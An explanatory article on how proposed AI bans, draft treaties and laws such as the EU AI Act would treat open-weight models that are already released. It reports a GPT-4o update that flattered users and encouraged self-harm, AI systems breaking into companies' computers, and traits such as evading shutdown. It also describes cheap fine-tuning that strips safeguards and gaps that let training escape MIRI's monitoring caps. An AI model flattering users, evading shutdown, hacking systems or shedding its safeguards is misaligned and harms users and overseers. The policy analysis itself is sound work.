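# Grandfathering released open-weight models under an AI ban

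## What a ban must decide about models already released

Grandfathering means exempting what already exists from a new rule. It is an issue for artificial intelligence because several groups have proposed bans on building AI beyond a certain level, while developers have already released many capable open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can download, run and alter them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for such releases, hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models. Lawmakers who forbid new systems must still decide whether people may keep, use and build on the old ones.

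### Weights, training and compute

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. The model converts text into numbers, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic units, and predicts the next piece of text. The weights set how strongly each unit acts on the units in the next layer. A training algorithm sets the weights, rather than a person. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm checks the model's output against billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake.

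The example here is SmolLM3, a small model that the company Hugging Face released in July 2025. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) gives its size as three billion weights, and the company's model card lists 11.2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) for its first training run.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For SmolLM3 that gives 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (11.2 × 10¹²), or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. For a sense of scale, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, reckon that 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000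 in 2025. SmolLM3 would occupy the same 16 chips for some twenty weeks. (Policy drafts often state the size of a computer in H100-equivalents, one H100-equivalent being the computing capacity of one such chip.)

Pre-training is the long first training run, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training is any later training that changes the weights. Its common form is fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. After pre-training SmolLM3, Hugging Face trained it on a further 140 billion tokens of worked reasoning, then fine-tuned it to follow instructions. By the same rule of thumb, the reasoning stage took about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly an eightieth of the pre-training compute. The border between the stages is unsettled. Hugging Face applies the word "midtraining" to those 140 billion tokens, whereas *Operationalising the Superficial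 Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) applies it to the last 3.2 trillion of the 11.2 trillion tokens that Hugging Face counts as pre-training. A statute that counted only pre-training compute would therefore need its own definition of pre-training.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It doesn't require the other model's weights, so it also works on closed models. According to Weights & Biases' *HuggingFace's new LLM SmolLM3*, Hugging Face filled gaps in its reasoning examples for SmolLM3 with text from Qwen3-32B, which is about ten times as large. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art model.

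Scaffolding is software around a model, such as tools, memory, planning loops and repeated attempts, that improves results without changing the weights. For example, someone could give SmolLM3 a search engine, a file for notes and a loop that retries a programming task until the tests pass. The model would probably complete more tasks, but an inspector who examined its weights would find no change.

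Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance out of a model. To compare different improvements, researchers convert each into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. If fine-tuning and scaffolding together gave SmolLM3 a gain of five on some task, it would perform that task like a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, even though its recorded training compute would have barely increased. This is the main difficulty with exempting any model based on what it was when the ban began.

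### Why a downloaded model differs from a hosted one

With a hosted service, the weights stay on the provider's machines and customers send requests to them. The provider can refuse a customer, watch for misuse, and change or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

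Nobody has a list of who made those downloads. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for casual misusers, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone stored or posted elsewhere. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a fix, too, reaches only the users who choose to install it. Copies also cross borders, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes, so one country's deletion order leaves copies abroad in place.

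A ban is somewhat easier to enforce on the largest open-weight models. Tse and colleagues observe that serving and fine-tuning these models takes substantial compute and expertise, which confines serious misuse of them to well-resourced actors. Large computers are also easier to find than files. But storing a copy takes only a disk, and a small model like SmolLM3 can be run and fine-tuned without substantial compute or expertise.

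Anyone with a copy can also turn it into a different model. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a critique of restrictions on open weights, objects that hosted models share this weakness. It cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of a hosted model through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, with ten examples and less than $0.20. The objection is fair as a point about safeguards, but it matters less for a ban, because a provider can close or screen its fine-tuning service on the day the law takes effect, and no one can block or screen fine-tuning on a stranger's computer.

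### Five designs for an exemption

Lawmakers can choose one of five basic designs or combine several. Whichever they choose, they must decide which copies and derivatives (models made by altering another model's weights) count as the exempted model, where to draw the line between exempt and banned models, and whether a holder may run, share or fine-tune the model.

The simplest rule exempts everything released before a cut-off date. Nobody has to delete anything, and disputes are about when a file first appeared and whether a version fine-tuned afterwards inherits the exemption. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants superintelligence research halted, takes a similar approach. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people using released models and would instead restrict large-scale further training of them. The drawback is that the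 most capable released models stay lawful, including any that later turn out to be dangerous.

A government could instead set an exemption threshold, a level of compute, size or capability below which a released model stays legal, and order a purge of the rest. The purge would legally require everyone to delete the models above the threshold and stop hosting or running them. Hosting sites, cloud companies and ordinary firms would mostly comply, but the government could not reach many private holders. The threshold also has to remain effective over time, because if people may freely fine-tune models just below it, some of those models will end up performing like the banned ones.

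Under a register of permitted models, people may hold only the models on an official list, and all others are unlawful, whatever their size. The authority can examine each model before listing it, which a general threshold doesn't allow. But with so many models in circulation, it would face an enormous queue, and any harmless model that nobody submitted would become illegal. The obvious way to identify each listed model is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters even one weight. This makes it easy to permit sharing exact copies, but a fine-tuned version would no longer match the list and would be unlawful unless the rules allowed for it.

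Licensed retention lets approved holders, such as a university or a government testing institute, keep models that others must delete, on conditions about storage, access and further training. The case for it is strongest in research because, as Tse and colleagues note, some work on how models function internally requires the weights themselves. A licence restores part of the control that a hosted service has, since an identifiable party is responsible for the copy, but it does nothing about unlicensed copies. Licensed holders would also have to secure their copies, and Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that even AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

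Finally, the exemption can have a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless it is renewed (the ban itself can have one too). This makes officials look at the exempted models again, which is useful because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same weights. But when the date arrives, the state faces the purge it had put off, with more copies in circulation and more businesses depending on them. Holders also have time to hide a copy before then. The rules need to cover derivatives here as well, or a version fine-tuned a week before expiry might stay exempt after the original's exemption ends.

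### Which files count as the exempted model

Suppose that lawmakers exempt SmolLM3 by name. A copy under another file name is the same model. Hugging Face also hosts litert-community's *SmolLM3-3B*, a conversion that compresses the weights to four bits each so that the model can run on a user's own device. Almost every stored number differs from the original, but the model has learned nothing new. Another version, slimed's *SmolLM3-3B-SFT*, was fine-tuned on a dataset about algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics. Even Hugging Face's own release is a merge. Weights & Biases report that the team combined the final weights with those of an earlier checkpoint. If someone merges an exempt model with one that is not exempt, the status of the result is unclear until the law settles it.

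Exempting only the exact file would outlaw the device version, which is probably no more capable than the original. If every descendant is exempt, a laboratory could start from SmolLM3, train it further with ten times its original compute, and call the result grandfathered. A limit on added compute is the natural compromise, but it has to apply to the total added by everyone who modifies the model. Open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification in several jurisdictions, as Casper and colleagues describe, and the weights do not record the training that went into them.

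A rule about derivatives, in the sense used here, would not cover models trained by distillation, because making them does not alter the original model's weights. If a purge covered Qwen3-32B, for example, SmolLM3 would still carry some of what it learned from that model's text. The rule would also exclude a student model that someone had deliberately trained to replace the purged teacher.

### What a holder may do

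SmolLM3 has an Apache-2.0 licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index. The licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A ban would have to override some of those permissions.

Allowing people to keep running a released model preserves most everyday uses, including private ones where the data must stay on site. It also permits scaffolding, the software built around a model, unless lawmakers want to regulate ordinary software that calls a model. A ban on sharing would stop lawful copies from multiplying, but it would limit lawful access to those who downloaded the model before the ban.

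Fine-tuning is the hardest permission to decide on. Bengio and colleagues list adaptation to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes among its uses, but it can also remove a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident. Holders can fine-tune a model in private, so a prohibition would depend largely on their good faith. Experience with licence terms is discouraging. Özcan and colleagues recall allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence expressly prohibited.

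### Closed lists, open classes and two kinds of error

An exemption can be a closed list of existing models, such as a register that takes no new entries, or an open class, such as all models below a compute threshold, which also admits future models. Scher and colleagues stress that better algorithms and data quickly raise what developers can achieve with a given amount of training compute. Under a threshold alone, a model trained three years into the ban with SmolLM3's 2 × 10²³ FLOP could therefore be considerably more capable than SmolLM3 and still be legal. Lawmakers can exclude new models by also requiring release before a set date, but this doesn't prevent new fine-tuning of the old ones.

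Wherever a ban draws the line, it can allow a dangerous model or purge a harmless one, because the line relies on a proxy for risk. Size is a crude proxy. Hugging Face reports that SmolLM3 outperforms two other three-billion-weight models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, yet a limit on the number of weights would treat all three the same. Training compute is a better proxy, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes it as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk, and records disagreement over whether to count post-training and the compute spent when a model is in use. If the count leaves those out, a small model with heavy post-training can fall below the limit while an old, inefficiently trained one exceeds it.

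Released models are easier to assess than future ones because evaluators can test them. But a test shows only the capabilities that evaluators managed to elicit, and someone with a better method may elicit more. Testing errors therefore tend to leave dangerous models available, and lowering the capability threshold for removal to compensate means removing more harmless ones.

The two errors also harm different people. If the state purges a harmless model, only those who obey bear the loss, such as a clinic that ran it offline or a researcher halfway through a study. The state can reverse that decision if somebody has kept an archived copy. Keeping a dangerous model is harder to put right because more copies accumulate in the meantime. But even a prompt purge would have missed the holders most determined to misuse the model, so it would have prevented less harm than it first appears. A correct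 decision can also become wrong later, because a model that was harmless when the ban began can become dangerous when somebody builds new scaffolding around it, even if its weights haven't changed.

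## What draft treaties and bills say about existing models

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would allow existing models to stay in use but limit further training on them. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their bill, which like the draft agreement is not law, would temporarily stop even minor fine-tuning of the largest models. By one account, it would also make some models illegal to possess.

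### MIRI's limits on training

Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the scale of AI training. Member states would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could carry out smaller ones freely. Post-training would have a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement would count as post-training, even if the developer considers it continued pre-training.

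Without that last rule, someone could take a model already well above 10²⁴ FLOP, train it with almost another 10²⁴ FLOP, and argue that this was a new run. The rule also avoids the dispute over where pre-training ends, because everything done to an old model after the agreement takes effect would count towards the lower cap.

The drafters treat old models this way because preventing their use seems infeasible to them, whereas large modifications require many expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. States would look for the chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check whether it was running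 existing models or training new ones.

The 10²⁴ FLOP threshold restricts new training and does not make any released model illegal. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. Training either model again from scratch would be illegal, but anyone with a copy could still legally run it.

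An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and is on the book's website. *A Tentative Draft* sets the same numerical limits and calls them guesses that need further study. Its council has 15 members, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, while the later agreement starts with only the United States and China so that fewer governments have to agree before the rules can change. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the earlier draft requires developers to send a report, including all the training code, to a new international agency before training starts. If the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, though the agency can extend that deadline.

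The book draft also requires the agency to assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation was trying to create superintelligence. A hospital that fine-tuned an old model past the cap would face the same presumption as a secret weapons project. A two-thirds majority of the council could prevent this by approving exceptions in fields such as medical technology, safety testing and self-driving cars.

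The book draft refers to AI "created" before the treaty enters into force, not AI released before then. Its article on training treats a company's private models the same way as those on Hugging Face, and sets no condition on publishing an older model's weights. Under that article alone, a company could finish a model just before the treaty took effect and release it afterwards. If governments take three years to agree on the treaty, models created during those years will also fall before the cut-off, and MIRI's reason for leaving older models in use will apply to them too.

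The same article does not list specific models to be deleted, though it could have. Its notes mention the Washington Naval Treaty, which listed by name the warships to be scrapped.

### How much training the cap allows

The 16-chip limit and the post-training cap depend on each other. Under the definitions in the book draft, one H100 performs 990 × 10¹² operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 16 perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. Dividing each of MIRI's limits by that speed gives the time the largest unmonitored cluster would need to reach that limit. Chips in real training runs spend some time waiting for data, so the table also gives the time at 40% of full speed.

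| Limit | At full speed | At 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (oversight begins) | 7 days | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training cap) | 73 days | 183 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (training ban) | 2 years | 5 years |

A group with an unmonitored cluster could therefore exceed the post-training cap, but it would probably need about half a year to do so, and five years to reach ten times the cap. Eight-bit arithmetic would roughly halve these times, because an H100 can do about twice as many of these simpler operations per second and the book draft counts each one in full. The group couldn't lawfully go faster by linking its cluster to somebody else's, because chips that work together over a network count as one cluster wherever they are.

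MIRI's cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training is much looser for small models, which are also the ones that private holders can most easily train. DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek made R1, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the cap allows about 3% more. For gpt-oss-120b, it allows 2% more. SmolLM3 took only 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the cap allows 50% more. A holder could repeat Hugging Face's whole reasoning stage for SmolLM3 four times before reaching the level where oversight begins, and forty times before reaching the cap.

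The cap might prevent important changes to a large model, such as turning it into a reasoning model. DeepSeek did this with V3 mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The compute estimates for V3 and the resulting model, R1, differ by about 10²⁴ FLOP. Both estimates are too rough for that difference to be reliable, but if the extra training used even a fifth of that amount, DeepSeek could not have made R1 from V3 in a single run under the cap.

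Copying an ability from another model takes far less compute than developing a new one. Suppose someone distils a strong model into an older one with 32 billion weights, using 1,000 worked examples of the kind that Bengio and colleagues describe. If each example has 10,000 tokens and the training goes through the set five times, it takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP by the six-operations rule. That is a ten-thousandth of the post-training cap, or ten minutes' work for 16 H100s. A post-training cap can slow the discovery of new abilities through large-scale training, but it hardly affects their spread between existing models. The best existing models roughly limit what copying can achieve, at least until developers learn to train better teacher models within the 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

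The book draft also bans "any post-training run exceeding 1e23 FLOP", but the article containing this ban doesn't add up successive runs on the same model. One group could train an open-weight model almost to the cap and publish the result, and a second group could continue from there. Anyone who kept each run below 10²² FLOP wouldn't have to report it. Applying the cap to each model's total post-training compute would close the gap in law, but inspectors would have to reconstruct that total from chip records, which wouldn't exist for small unmonitored clusters.

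The first months would also be a weak point, because the draft gives states 120 days to find their large clusters and move them into declared facilities. A firm with 1,000 H100s, running at 40% of full speed, could do 10²³ FLOP of training in three days. The cap would already apply to the firm, but inspectors might not yet know that its cluster existed.

For the largest models, memory may matter more than speed. Sixteen H100s together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory. That is enough to run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, but ordinary fine-tuning of all of them needs several times as much, because the training software stores extra numbers for every weight. People can partly avoid this by training a small set of added weights and leaving the originals unchanged. Even so, the chip limit probably restricts changes to R1 more than one would expect from the operation count, and it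 hardly restricts use of the model.

### Scaffolding under the MIRI drafts

The training limits don't cover scaffolding, such as a tool loop or a notes file. The book draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which scaffolding doesn't do. The draft separately defines the "methods used to create frontier models", which include model designs, training algorithms and the generation of training data, but exclude methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. The draft doesn't name scaffolding, but it fits the same description.

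The research restrictions might still apply to some of this work. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would keep the prohibition as narrow as possible. It might arguably cover a laboratory that studied how to make old models far more capable through scaffolding, although the definition in the book draft suggests otherwise. It almost certainly wouldn't cover someone who built a better coding assistant around gpt-oss-120b. The book draft lets the agency's director-general change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The method might already be public by the time the director-general acts.

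The remaining limit is on hardware. Scaffolding often works by making many attempts or letting the model think for longer, and both take computing time, which sixteen H100s can supply only in limited amounts. But companies are allowed to run existing models in a monitored facility, where they could use thousands of chips to run a heavily scaffolded one.

Scher and colleagues write that an innovation that made much better use of fine-tuning or inference (running a trained model) would be a major risk to the agreement, and might come with little warning. They see early signs of this in OpenAI's o-series, models that improve their answers by using more computation on each one. They propose acting soon, before such methods mature. This would help with new models, but it would not protect against someone later finding a better way to use existing ones.

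In distillation, the limits count the computation used to train the student but not the computation the teacher uses to write the examples, because that is inference. If the student is an old model, the cap is 10²³ FLOP. If it is a new one, the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems broke into other companies' computers. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, and pause advanced AI development until the department was working and had made its safety rules.

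The pause would apply to advanced systems, which the House version generally defines as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The head of the department would adjust this threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was still unreleased.

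The word "unreleased" seems to make this a grandfather clause. Large models already on the market when the pause began could stay in use, but companies could not release models they had finished and kept internal. This exemption is narrower than MIRI's, which would depend on when the developer created the model. It would remove the incentive to finish a model just before the deadline and publish it later, though it might encourage companies to release models early.

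The bill's compute threshold is ten times higher than MIRI's, so DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b all fall below it. The pause would not affect people who fine-tuned these models, at least until total training compute approached 10²⁵ operations. For models above the threshold, the bill is much stricter than MIRI's agreement because it prohibits all fine-tuning, not just fine-tuning beyond some amount. The ten-minute distillation run described earlier would be illegal if the student were a covered model.

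Officials could enforce that against a company that offers fine-tuning as an online service, but they would have little chance of detecting fine-tuning on a private computer. MIRI's cap permits many small changes, but inspectors have some hope of finding the changes it prohibits, because those take a large cluster or a long time. MIRI's approach seems more realistic for open-weight models.

A complete freeze would also prevent developers from repairing a model's faults, which they often do by training it further. Unless the law made an exception, the maker of a covered open-weight model couldn't publish a safer version during the pause. The department's powers might provide that exception. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order potentially dangerous systems to be modified, disconnected from the internet or rendered inoperative.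 It could send such orders for an open-weight model to Hugging Face and cloud companies, but not to the unknown holders of private copies.

### When a released model would be illegal under the bill

The permanent ban could affect released models more than the pause does. Tom's Guide reports that the ban would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, describes a broader ban that also covers possession, funding, and systems that show precursor traits of superintelligence. These traits include evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and recursive self-improvement.

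A downloadable model could have one of these traits long before it surpassed people in most fields. If HK01's account is right, possessing such a model would be illegal however little compute was used to train it. The bill would then combine a compute-based pause with a capability-based purge, which would cover small but dangerous models below the 10²⁵ threshold. Ordinary holders would have to rely on someone else's tests, because they can look up a model's training compute but can't easily find out whether it helps with weapons design.

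The sponsors' descriptions of superintelligence differ on a point that matters a great deal for open-weight models. Sanders and Casar's undated summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding those of humans across a broad range of tasks. Their press release on the bill's introduction, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives a narrower definition that requires a system to exceed human abilities across most domains and omits the phrase about modification. Under both definitions, a system also counts if it could disempower humanity.

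The wording about modification would address fine-tuning directly, because an official could judge a model by what people might easily turn it into, without waiting for someone to do it. But a model's legal status would then depend on the best modification method known at the time. A file lawful in March could become unlawful in April because a researcher had published a cheaper way to train it, and its owner might never hear of this. The summary also doesn't define "easily", and a week on 16 H100s would be easy for a company but beyond most individuals.

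Neither the summary nor the press release includes a separate rule for models already released. Both give the department the job of supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligence. Removal would be hard to supervise for an open-weight model because people who already have the weights can decline to install an altered version.

The penalties could make some private holders comply. Tom's Guide reports that individuals with no link to a company, as well as certain company decision-makers, could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. A hobbyist who fine-tuned a covered model might be at risk, depending on which provisions carry that penalty. Companies would also need authorisation to distribute qualifying advanced models. If "distribute" includes keeping an old file available for download, hosting sites would have to apply for authorisation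 or remove the file. Tom's Guide expects the bill to mainly affect future models and notes that it wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later. Both went to committee. Republicans controlled Congress at the time and the bill had little prospect of passing, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November, according to HK01, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, called for a pause and a superintelligence ban to top the party's agenda on the first day of the new Congress. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them and could then change how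 they treat released models. President Trump, who has resisted stricter federal oversight, could veto any bill that passes.

### Whether to leave old models in use

MIRI's decision to tolerate the use of existing models has a good deal in its favour. Only the law-abiding would follow an order to delete them, and enforcing it would add a search for files to an already difficult search for chips. Because Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current AI applications, they can also offer governments and businesses a ban that lets them keep the tools they already use.

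But the argument assumes, as Scher and colleagues concede, that existing models are safe enough to run. If a model that can cause a catastrophe through inference already exists, they write, governments must control inference as well as training. The same applies to a model that can automate much of AI development, because it could find better algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. Their agreement concentrates on training, and they expect controls on inference to be more invasive.

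The monitoring already in MIRI's agreement would help more with the second case than with the first. To automate AI research, a company would presumably run many copies of a model at once, which takes many chips, and the agreement would require those chips to be in monitored facilities. Inspectors who can already distinguish inference from training might, with more intrusive checks, also find out which model was running. A model that helped one person make a biological weapon would need far less hardware. A model the size of DeepSeek-R1 fits on 16 H100s, which the agreement leaves unmonitored.

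Other proposals show how hard it is to limit use. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023) would mainly ban the development of systems above a compute limit. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed at which a system may run at 10²⁰ operations a second. A speed cap can apply to old models as well as new ones. But 10²⁰ operations a second is the full output of about 100,000 H100s, more than 6,000 times that of the largest cluster MIRI's proposal would leave unmonitored. The cap would limit an enormous automated research effort but have no effect on a single dangerous user.

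Delay makes MIRI's assumption harder to defend. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged their plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that further advances could weaken it. The break-ins that Sanders's office cites happened the following summer. They are only indirect evidence about open-weight models, because they involved the companies' own systems, which the companies could shut down. Still, if a model with similar abilities were released for download before an agreement took effect, MIRI's rules would let people keep using it.

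Governments need not permit every use of a released model just because stopping all use is difficult. States could require hosting sites to remove a model, and monitored data centres to stop running it, once tests had found it dangerous. They could add this requirement to MIRI's agreement without changing the training limits. Determined holders would keep their copies, but fewer people would obtain the model afterwards, and nobody could lawfully run it on thousands of chips.

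## How existing laws and disputes have treated released models

No government has applied a ban on advanced AI to models that people have already downloaded, but several have faced the same problem when writing narrower rules. The European Union gave older models a later deadline to comply, while American and Chinese officials drafted export controls that did not cover published weights. In the second half of 2026, American officials and companies argued about whether to ban individual Chinese models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone furthest by ordering companies to destroy models, though none of those models were available to download.

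### A later deadline in Europe

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Act's *Article 111* gives providers until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market. SmolLM3 took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train and was released in July 2025, so its provider gets the two extra years, but would not have if it had released the model that September.

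The later deadline mostly postpones paperwork. According to slides by the compliance company Nemko, providers of older models don't have to retrain them, or make them unlearn anything, where this is impossible or the training data is too hard to retrieve. They must, however, explain the problem in their copyright policy and data summary. These duties fall on the provider, so someone who has only downloaded the model doesn't have to do anything in 2027. If the provider has closed by then, there may be nobody left to write the documents.

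Article 111 has looser rules for older high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. These are exempt from the Act indefinitely unless someone significantly changes their design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The cut-off for this exemption was originally 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, moved it to the date the high-risk rules begin to apply, so any postponement of those rules also exempts more systems. The Omnibus left the 2027 deadline for general-purpose models unchanged. It also gave older systems that generate text, images, audio or video until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial.

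The Act's exemption for older high-risk systems does not extend to Article 5, which bans practices such as social scoring outright. European legislators therefore exempted old systems from design and documentation duties but not from the bans. That is a useful precedent for anyone who wants a ban to cover existing models, but a limited one, because Article 5 prohibits practices, and a company can stop scoring citizens without deleting its model.

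### When a modified model becomes a new one

*Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), which the law firm Simmons & Simmons published a month before the general-purpose rules began, argues that when an older model is fine-tuned after the cut-off, the new version should always get the same extra time to comply as the original. Otherwise a retailer that adjusted a few parameters would have to comply at once, and could face private lawsuits, while the maker of the whole model had until 2027. The retailer would also struggle to document its changes to a model whose maker had not yet documented anything. The firm thinks any line between minor and substantial changes would be arbitrary.

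This is a reasonable argument about paperwork, but a ban that followed it would let developers keep training exempt models without limit. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a threshold, treating someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original figure use a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original belongs to the Act's most powerful class. These new providers only have to document their own changes, which answers part of Simmons & Simmons's complaint. The approach suggests that a modification above the threshold gets no extra time if it reaches the market after August 2025, and that a smaller one creates no new provider.

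California's legislature had already passed a safety bill with fixed thresholds, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a separate covered model, with its own responsible developer, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The table compares both thresholds with MIRI's cap on further training.

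| Original model | EU guideline | SB 1047 | MIRI cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (2 × 10²³ FLOP) | 7 × 10²² | not covered | 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | not covered | 10²³ |
| A model of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²³ |

A modifier who crosses the European threshold takes on legal duties, whereas MIRI would forbid the training. But the European threshold is a very permissive measure of how much a model has changed. An outsider who had turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 with 10²⁴ FLOP, the rough figure given earlier, would have used almost exactly the threshold amount of compute. The ten-minute distillation run described earlier used about three thousand times less compute than the lowest threshold possible under the guideline. A ban that copied the one-third rule would allow nearly all the fine-tuning that people do with released models.

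On paper, SB 1047 handled smaller changes better. A version fine-tuned with less compute than the bill's threshold remained a derivative, and the original developer kept some responsibility for it. The definition of a derivative also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, so it covered scaffolding, which most compute rules don't cover. But the bill's shutdown requirement applied only to copies and derivatives that the developer controlled.

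Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower transparency law. Its threshold is also 10²⁶ operations, but the total includes both the original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer. This prevents a company from staying under the threshold by splitting its own work into small runs. It is less effective for an open-weight model that many different parties modify.

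### Published weights under American export controls

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced American models to many countries. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because, according to a leaked draft described in Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know*, government experts expected models of that size to help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and to enable advanced military and intelligence applications.

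Even so, the rule excluded any model whose weights were public. American export law generally doesn't control information that anyone can obtain, and requiring a licence for a file on a public website would have achieved little. The department also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because there was no point in blocking their export if foreign buyers could download something better for free.

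This meant that the rule's threshold for controlling closed models could rise each time somebody published a stronger model. The threshold could hardly fall again, because people would keep their copies of the stronger model.

That makes sense for an export control, which tries to preserve a lead over other countries. In a ban, it would let whoever was least willing to comply set the threshold. One laboratory that published a powerful model, or one thief who leaked it, would make every weaker model legal. Legislators could avoid this by fixing the reference to the best model available on a set date, but that would turn the rule back into an ordinary fixed threshold.

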